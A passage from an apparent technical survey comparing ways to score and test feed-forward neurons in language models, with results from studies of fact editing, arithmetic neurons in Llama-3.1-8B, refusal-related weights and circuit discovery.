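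This can happen because adding a vector $z_i$ to a neuron's output vector changes the neuron's contribution to the residual stream by $a_i z_i$. As long as the activation $a_i$ isn't zero, we can choose $z_i$ to make that change whatever we like. To raise a new answer's logit by 5 through a last-layer neuron with an activation of 2, we need a vector whose dot product with that token's unembedding vector is 2.5 (ignoring normalisation). With an activation of 0.1, we need a dot product of 50. The larger edit works just as well on this prompt, even if the neuron had nothing to do with the old answer.

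#### Editing selected and random neurons

*Precise Localization of Memories* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests this directly with an editing method called FiNE. For each token of the old answer, FiNE selects the neurons with the highest direct contribution scores, which gives about 20 neurons per fact. It excludes the last few layers because edits there damaged the model's fluency. FiNE then learns a vector to add to each selected neuron's output vector to make the new answer likely. Penalties discourage edits that change the model's other predictions or make it repeat the new answer endlessly.

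They compared this with applying the same editing procedure to random neurons. The table gives the results on a set of false facts they taught the models.

| Model and neurons | New answer given (%) | New answer given when the subject has another name (%) | Other facts about the subject unchanged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, selected | 99.8 | 90.6 | 84.2 |
| GPT-J, random | 85.6 | 60.8 | 85.0 |
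| LLaMA-2, selected | 99.9 | 89.8 | 92.6 |
| LLaMA-2, random | 98.9 | 73.9 | 89.4 |
| LLaMA-3, selected | 100.0 | 89.6 | 90.5 |
| LLaMA-3, random | 100.0 | 79.0 | 84.1 |

In LLaMA-3, editing random neurons was just as effective at making the model give the new answer as editing the selected ones. When Pan and colleagues restricted the selection in LLaMA-2 to a single layer, at least 99% of the edits succeeded whether that layer was 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25. Success on the edited question is therefore almost no evidence that the selected neurons produced the old answer.

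In LLaMA-2, ROME left other facts about the subject unchanged 49.1% of the time, compared with 92.6% for FiNE and 89.4% for editing random neurons. Most of FiNE's improvement over ROME therefore probably came from changing only a few neurons, rather than from locating them precisely.

The results are more favourable in the second column, where the question used another name for the subject. Edits to selected neurons carried over more often than edits to random ones, by 11 to 30 percentage points. This suggests that the selected neurons are active whenever the model processes the subject and the relation, not just for one wording. Some of the advantage may come from activation alone, because Pan and colleagues didn't match the random neurons to the selected ones on activation.

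They also included an editing method based on knowledge neurons. After this editing, LLaMA-2 produced the new answer 21.3% of the time, compared with 27.0% before editing. The results were similar in GPT-J and LLaMA-3, which supports Niu and colleagues' finding that changing these neurons rarely changes the model's answer.

The tests of unrelated facts almost always keep the subject and change the relation, and fewer than 1% use a different subject. This gap matters because the direct contribution score selects neurons by the answer they promote. To change the citizenship of the actress Pooja Hegde from India to Terengganu, for example, FiNE selected neurons in LLaMA-2 with "India" and "Indian" among their top tokens. These neurons are probably active on questions about many other Indian people. A better test would be to ask for those people's citizenship after the edit.

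## Comparing the methods and choosing among them

A score selects a set of neurons, and an intervention then tests that set. To choose between scores, we need to know how their selections differ and which do better in the same test.

### Three neurons, three rankings

Suppose three neurons help a model produce "Paris". The table gives each neuron's activation, how much it adds directly to the token's logit, and how much the logit falls when we zero the neuron and recompute the later layers.

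| Neuron | Activation | Direct effect | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 1.5 |
| C | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

B adds nothing directly to the logit, but removing B lowers A's activation from 1 to 0.25. A's contribution to the logit then falls from 2.0 to 0.5, so B's total effect is 1.5.

Activation ranks the neurons C, B, A. Direct effect ranks them A, C, B, and total effect ranks them A, B, C. The most active neuron has the smallest total effect.

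Adding A's and B's total effects counts B's 1.5 twice, because it is already part of A's 2.0. The three total effects sum to 3.6, but removing all three neurons lowers the logit by only 2.1. The direct effects sum to 2.1, but they attribute none of it to B.

Now suppose we can select only two neurons. The result depends on whether we test them by removing them or by keeping them.

| Top two by | Neurons | Fall in the logit when we remove them | Contribution left when we keep only them |
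|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | C and B | 1.6 | 0.1 |
| Direct effect | A and C | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| Total effect | A and B | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Removing the selected neurons slightly favours direct effect, even though C hardly matters, because removing A already removes B's effect. Keeping only the selected neurons strongly favours total effect, because A depends on B. A comparison that uses only removal, such as Yu and Ananiadou's table of eight scores, can therefore hide the benefit of finding neurons like B.

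### Eight scores in the same causal test

Shilov and colleagues compared eight scores with tests of both kinds. For each score, they took the five highest-scoring neurons in each layer at the last position of each of one million prompts, grouped the neurons into communities, and ran their three intervention tests. The table shows the share of 852,263 prompts on which at least one of the first 10,000 communities passed.

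| Score | Prompts covered |
|---|---|
| Activation times gradient of the top token's log probability | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation times the same gradient | 9.04% |
| Activation times gradient for the token that came next in the text | 8.88% |
| Activation times gradient of the gap between the top two tokens | 8.74% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation times length of output vector | 2.74% |
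| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation alone | 2.53% |
| Shuffled communities | 2.91% |

Changing the target token worsens the result by about one percentage point, while leaving out the gradient worsens it by more than seven. All three scores without a gradient do slightly worse than the shuffled communities. The shuffled communities are a strong baseline because they reuse neurons that activation times gradient had already selected.

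The gradient alone does worse because it ignores how much zeroing a neuron changes its activation. Setting an activation of 0.01 to zero will usually change the output very little, even when the gradient is steep.

The figures measure how useful each score is for building communities, which is different from how accurately it ranks neurons on one prompt. Because five neurons are taken from every layer, errors about which layers matter don't lower a score's figures. The tests also suit activation times gradient, because they zero neurons at the last position and that score estimates the effect of this change.

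With so many prompts, sampling error is only about 0.03 percentage points. But Shilov and colleagues report that their method is sensitive to the data used to build the communities, so a one-point gap between two gradient scores is much less reliable than the seven-point gap.

The comparison contains no score based on the unembedding matrix. It also leaves out integrated gradients and RelP.

Chen and colleagues got a similar result for activation alone in Llama-2-7B. Zeroing the most active neurons changed whether the answer was correct on only 0.1% of school questions and 0.3% of language questions, compared with 3.8% and 16.0% for neurons chosen by their version of Dai and colleagues' gradient method. The exception is Kavuri and colleagues' ten-sentence test, in which the most active neurons had the largest effect, perhaps because removing them damaged the model generally.

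### Recovering known addition neurons

Another way to test a score is to see whether it finds neurons that researchers have already identified by other means. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, identified such a set in Llama-3.1-8B. They studied ordinary addition and questions about months, weekdays and hours, such as "What month is six months after August?" They found the neurons in two steps.

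1. **Find where the model represents the answer.** They trained a method called distributed alignment search to find a small set of directions in the residual stream. If they copied the part of the vector in those directions from one prompt to another, the model should give the first prompt's answer. Just after the feed-forward layer in layer 18, this worked almost every time.
2. **Find the neurons that write there.** They measured what fraction of each layer-18 neuron's output vector lies in those directions and kept the neurons above 0.4.

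If the columns of $R$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the learned directions, the fraction is

$$\omega_i = \frac{\lVert R^{\top} v_i \rVert}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

The addition analysis used 16 directions out of 4,096. A random vector would therefore score about 0.06, which makes the cut-off of 0.4 demanding. That cut-off left 28 neurons for addition, 26 for hours, 16 for months and 15 for weekdays. Nearly all the neurons in the three smaller sets were also in the addition set.

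Zeroing the 28 neurons reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. When Feucht and colleagues instead zeroed all the other feed-forward neurons in layer 18, accuracy fell only to 86%. So these 28 neurons account for most of the layer's contribution to addition, although the other layers were left intact in both tests.

Shilov and colleagues then scored the layer-18 neurons by activation times gradient on 256 prompts of each kind and looked for the known neurons among the 40 with the highest average scores.

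| Kind of question | Known neurons | Found in the top 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 28 | 17 (60.7%) |
| Hours | 26 | 20 (76.9%) |
| Months | 16 | 13 (81.3%) |
| Weekdays | 15 | 14 (93.3%) |

A random selection of 40 neurons would contain about 0.08 of the 28 addition neurons on average, so the score clearly identifies them better than chance. But Shilov and colleagues searched only layer 18, where they already knew the neurons to be, so the result doesn't show that they could have used the score to find that layer.

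The 11 addition neurons outside the gradient score's top 40 may be ranked correctly. The fraction $\omega_i$ ignores both the activation and the length of the output vector, so a neuron can point in the right direction while adding very little. Feucht and colleagues also think they missed some neurons, since the drop to 86% came mostly from sums of two large numbers. Some of the other 23 neurons in the top 40 may therefore belong on their list. Zeroing the 11 neurons and the 23 neurons separately would help settle which list is better.

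Unembedding scores might do badly on the same test. At layer 18 the model seems to represent "six months after August" as the number 14, which later layers convert to "February". When Feucht and colleagues copied the layer-18 answer from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February" rather than "14". Two of the 28 neurons respond to whether the sum is odd or even, and zeroing just those two moves probability to neighbouring months. A neuron that writes "even" for later layers to use could contribute almost nothing directly to "February".

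### Unembedding scores against gradient scores

No study described so far ranks the same feed-forward neurons by both an unembedding score and a gradient score and then tests both rankings by intervention. Pan and colleagues' study of image captions comes closest, but its comparison favours their own score by design, and they didn't intervene on the neurons that the gradient method selected. The later comparison of FiNE with editing based on knowledge neurons doesn't show which score is better either, because the two methods also edit the neurons differently.

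*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than? (2023)* tests whether unembedding a late neuron's output correctly measures its direct effect, by removing only the direct path from late neurons to the output. The results differ from the vocabulary projections only in size, so unembedding appears to measure the direct effect correctly for those neurons.

A component's direct effect can differ greatly from its total effect, though the evidence for this comes from components larger than neurons. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale? (2023)* measures both effects for 45 components of Chinchilla, chosen for their high direct effects on the answer to multiple-choice questions. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. One attention head in layer 24 had a very large total effect, most of which passed through later heads. Since the study selected components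 by direct effect, it couldn't have found one like neuron B, which has no direct effect.

Selecting components by their direct effects can also make the list too long. In a transformer trained to find formulas that fit data, *Explaining the Explainer (2026)* finds that this method gives larger circuits than replacing activations does, and gives no clear cutoff. The paper uses the same thresholding procedure for both methods and describes that choice as arbitrary.

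Researchers can compare direct and gradient scores on their own prompts with one forward and one backward pass. When the output measure is a logit, the two scores should nearly match in the last layer, so a large difference there suggests a programming error. In earlier layers, the gradient score minus the direct score (divided by the final normalisation scale) estimates how much of the effect passes through later layers. For neuron B, that difference would be 1.5.

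### How much the lists overlap

Related methods sometimes agree closely. RelP and integrated gradients shared 44 of their top 50 neurons in the study of agreement in Pythia-1B. But *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) found far less agreement between integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation, the method RelP takes its rules from.

They looked for units that, when zeroed, make a model refuse harmful requests. Their units are rows of the weight matrices in both attention and feed-forward layers, so a gated neuron corresponds to two units. They compared the top 1% of each ranking by dividing the number of rows on both lists by the number on at least one. This gave 3% to 6%, so each list shared roughly 6% to 11% of its rows with the other. Two random lists of that length would give 0.5%.

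Zeroing the rows that either method selected nevertheless raised Llama-3.1-8B's refusals of requests involving hate or crime to between 82% and 95%. Relevance propagation was also compared with zeroing the same number of random rows in each layer. In that comparison, the model refused 27% of hateful requests with the random rows zeroed and 81% with the selected rows zeroed. Low overlap between two lists can therefore mean that many units in the model could produce the effect, not that one list is wrong.

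A ranking can also be highly repeatable but poor. Eswar and colleagues ranked rows by mean activation using 8 text samples and again using 128, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.994. Relevance propagation was less stable, at 0.913. When they zeroed the 30% of rows that each method ranked least important, perplexity rose to about 140,000 with mean activation, 830 with relevance propagation and 98 with integrated gradients. Getting the same neurons from a new sample of prompts is therefore weak evidence that those neurons matter.

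Two gradient methods can make the same errors, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge (2026)* compares two such methods with ACDC, which removes connections and checks whether the output changes. The gradient methods shared about ten times as many of their top 200 connections with each other as either shared with ACDC, though the overlap with ACDC was still well above chance. The gap was much smaller for whole components in Gemma-3-12B, where the overlap was 0.37 between the gradient methods and about 0.3 with ACDC. These figures come from only ten pairs of prompts.

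Gradient estimates can also differ a lot from the effects they are meant to approximate. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery (2023)* reports that, for connections between components, the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the effects of actual replacement. Even if the effects of single neurons are easier to approximate, the top candidates still need to be checked by intervention.

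Correlation methods also rank neurons differently from one another. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models (2023)* finds that in BERT, a ranking taken directly from activations overlapped by up to 66% with one from a trained probe, while two rankings taken directly from activations overlapped by at most 30%. We therefore can't tell which rankings will be similar just from the kind of method that produced them.

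### What each method can answer

The table counts the runs needed to score every neuron on one prompt, except where it gives another unit.

| Method | Question it answers | Passes needed | Blind spot | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contribution | How much does the neuron add to this token's logit? | One forward | Effects through later layers or the final scale | Late neurons that promote a particular token |
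| Log-probability increase | How much does the neuron raise the token's log probability at its own layer? | One forward, plus dot products with the whole vocabulary | Effects through later layers, and rivals that emerge later | Neurons that favour the token over its rivals |
| Activation times gradient | Roughly how much would the output change without the neuron? | One forward, one backward | Saturation, and large effects that nearly cancel | A first list of candidates at any depth |
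| Integrated gradients | What is the neuron's share of the change along a path from the baseline? | Usually 10 to 20 forward and backward | States along the path that real text never produces | Checking a result where one gradient may mislead |
| RelP | How much of the output passes through the neuron if attention weights and scales stay fixed? | One forward, one backward | Neurons that redirect attention or change the final scale | Small circuits for a well-defined behaviour |
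| Correlation | Does the neuron respond to a property of the input? | One forward per labelled input | Whether the neuron affects the output | Finding neurons for a property that many texts share |
| Ablation | What happens without these neurons? | One forward per neuron or set | Redundancy and self-repair | Testing candidates from any other method |

Attribution patching takes one more forward pass than activation times gradient, for its second prompt.

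### Choosing a method for three cases

**For one prompt**, a good approach is to rank neurons by activation times gradient and, separately, by direct contribution score, then zero perhaps the top 30 from each list one at a time. This needs at most 60 more runs. Zeroing them in groups afterwards checks for redundancy. A neuron like A will rank highly on both lists, and one like B only on the gradient list. Neurons that rank highly only on the direct list are somewhat suspect, because a later layer may be cancelling what they add.

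The gradient should cover every position in the prompt, so that the search includes neurons that are active only at "France".

**For one behaviour over many prompts**, such as subject-verb agreement, RelP is the best starting point if the prompts come in matched pairs. In experiments on agreement by Arora and colleagues and by Jafari and colleagues, it matched or beat integrated gradients, which is slower. Interventions can then shorten the list of candidates. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* began with RelP candidates in Pythia-1B and finished with 18 neurons and one attention head. This circuit was nearly as necessary and sufficient as the part of the model it came from, which has about 6,000 times as many feed-forward neurons. Some of the circuit's neurons oppose the correct verb, so a search for only positive scores would have missed them. The paper doesn't claim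 that the circuit is complete, since another attention head and some neurons at prepositions also carry information about grammatical number.

The scoring is worth repeating with integrated gradients, especially for a behaviour other than agreement. In the refusal experiments, integrated gradients did better than relevance propagation in 9 of 10 comparisons on two small Llama models, but the two methods split the comparisons evenly on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. If the behaviour depends on where the model attends, ordinary gradients or direct interventions are safer than RelP.

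**For a search without a hypothesis**, activation times gradient has the best evidence, which comes from its use as the first step in Shilov and colleagues' search for communities. The method also has to be fast. Integrated gradients with 16 steps took Chen and colleagues about 40 seconds per prompt on three V100 GPUs, so ten million prompts would take almost 13 years on the same hardware.

If the search starts from labelled texts, for example in French and other languages, ranking neurons by average precision takes less compute and gives a first list to test by intervention.

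An empty result from either search is hard to interpret because, as Shilov and colleagues point out, the model may rarely use a group of neurons on the prompts, or the gradient score may rank those neurons too low. For a behaviour that matters, the next step would be to collect prompts that show it and use the paired method.
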